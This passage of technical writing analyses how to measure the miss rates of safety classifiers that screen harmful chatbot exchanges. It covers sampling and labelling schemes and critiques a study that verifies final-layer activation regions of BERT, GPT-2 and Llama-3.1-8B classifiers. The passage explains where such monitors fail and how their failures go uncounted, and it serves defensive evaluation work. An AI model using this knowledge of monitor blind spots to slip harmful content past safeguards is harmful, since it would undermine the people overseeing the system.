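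The resulting certificate covers only harmful exchanges that the screen selects. If the classifier misses all the others, its true miss rate could be 11.8% even though the 2% certificate is correct for the selected ones. This is a serious concern when the screen and the classifier were trained on similar attacks, because they will tend to miss the same exchanges. A screen works better if it is a different kind of model from the classifier. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, the scores of a probe and a fine-tuned classifier were less correlated than those of two fine-tuned classifiers. Choosing exchanges by keyword, or from accounts that the classifier has already flagged, also biases the sample towards familiar attacks.

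Sampling the remaining traffic at random removes the bias but brings back much of the labelling. Suppose the developer labels one in every 1,000 unselected exchanges and gives each a weight of 1,000, so that a single miss counts as 1,000. To show that the unselected traffic contains at most 1% of all harmful exchanges, which is one in a million of all exchanges, the developer would need to label about 3 million exchanges without finding a harmful one. Targeted sampling therefore saves labels only if the developer assumes that the screen overlooks very few harmful exchanges.

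A language model could do most of the labelling. If it wrongly marked 0.1% of harmless exchanges, people would check about 1,650 marked exchanges instead of 1.5 million. But harmful exchanges that both the labelling model and the classifier missed would not be counted, so the classifier's measured miss rate would still be too low.

### Verifying a region of activation space

Formal verification aims to prove that a classifier flags every input in some region, including inputs that nobody has tried. A small neighbourhood around a text prompt has no natural definition, and error bounds become very loose when calculated through a whole transformer. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, avoid both problems by verifying only the final layer. They trained three classifiers from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, ran 10,000 toxic prompts through each one, and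 recorded the activations entering its final layer.

The simplest region is a box around these activations, with its sides along their principal directions. The final layer computes a score $w\cdot x+b$ from the activation vector $x$. If coordinate $i$ ranges from $l_i$ to $u_i$ in the box, the lowest score anywhere in it is

$$z_{\min}=b+\sum_{i=1}^d\min(w_il_i,\;w_iu_i).$$

For each side of the box, the formula takes the end that gives the lower $z$, so the calculation is exact and needs only one pass through the coordinates. If $z_{\min}$ is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box. Otherwise the box contains at least one point it doesn't flag.

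Kezins and colleagues tried a single box and sets of smaller boxes around clusters of activations, and found counterexamples in every configuration for all three classifiers. They also fitted Gaussian distributions to the activations and calculated how much of the fitted probability lies above the threshold. The table gives this share at a threshold that balances the two kinds of error and at one low enough to catch all 100 harmful test prompts.

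| Classifier | Gaussian share, balanced threshold | Gaussian share, low threshold | Harmful test prompts caught, balanced threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 55% | 100% | 86% |
| GPT-2 | 90% | 98% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 80% | 100% |

The two thresholds are the same for Llama-3.1-8B. At the threshold where BERT reached 100%, it also flagged 59 of 100 harmless test prompts. The 100% must be rounded, since at least one of the 10,000 toxic prompts scored below that threshold.

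The counterexamples are points in activation space. Nobody can turn these points back into text, and there may be no prompt that produces them. A prompt is especially unlikely to land on the worst corner of a box, where every coordinate takes its worst value at once. For example, if 4,096 coordinates made independent contributions to the score, each uniformly distributed over a range of the same width, the worst corner's score would be 111 standard deviations below the average.

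Kezins and colleagues reply that the classifiers also fail on real prompts. Some of the 10,000 toxic prompts scored far below the thresholds, as low as 0.003 for Llama-3.1-8B, whose threshold is 0.80. This confirms that the classifiers miss some attacks, but it also means that the single box was certain to contain a counterexample before it was checked, because it was drawn around prompts that the classifier had missed.

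The boxes also fit new prompts poorly. The single box for Llama-3.1-8B contained only 23% of the harmful test prompts, so even a successful proof would not have covered most of them. The box for GPT-2 contained 83%, but it also contained at least 44 of the 100 harmless ones, and a classifier verified on that box would have to flag those too.

The Gaussian shares are estimates, not bounds, because they depend on how well the Gaussians describe the activations. For BERT, the Gaussian share is 55%, far below the 86% measured on test prompts. The 10,000 toxic prompts were not used in training, and each classifier had already processed all of them. If they are independent draws, counting how many each classifier flagged would give its miss rate on such prompts to within 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence (illustrative). Neither method would cover kinds of harm absent from the 10,000 prompts,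 such as requests for help with weapons.
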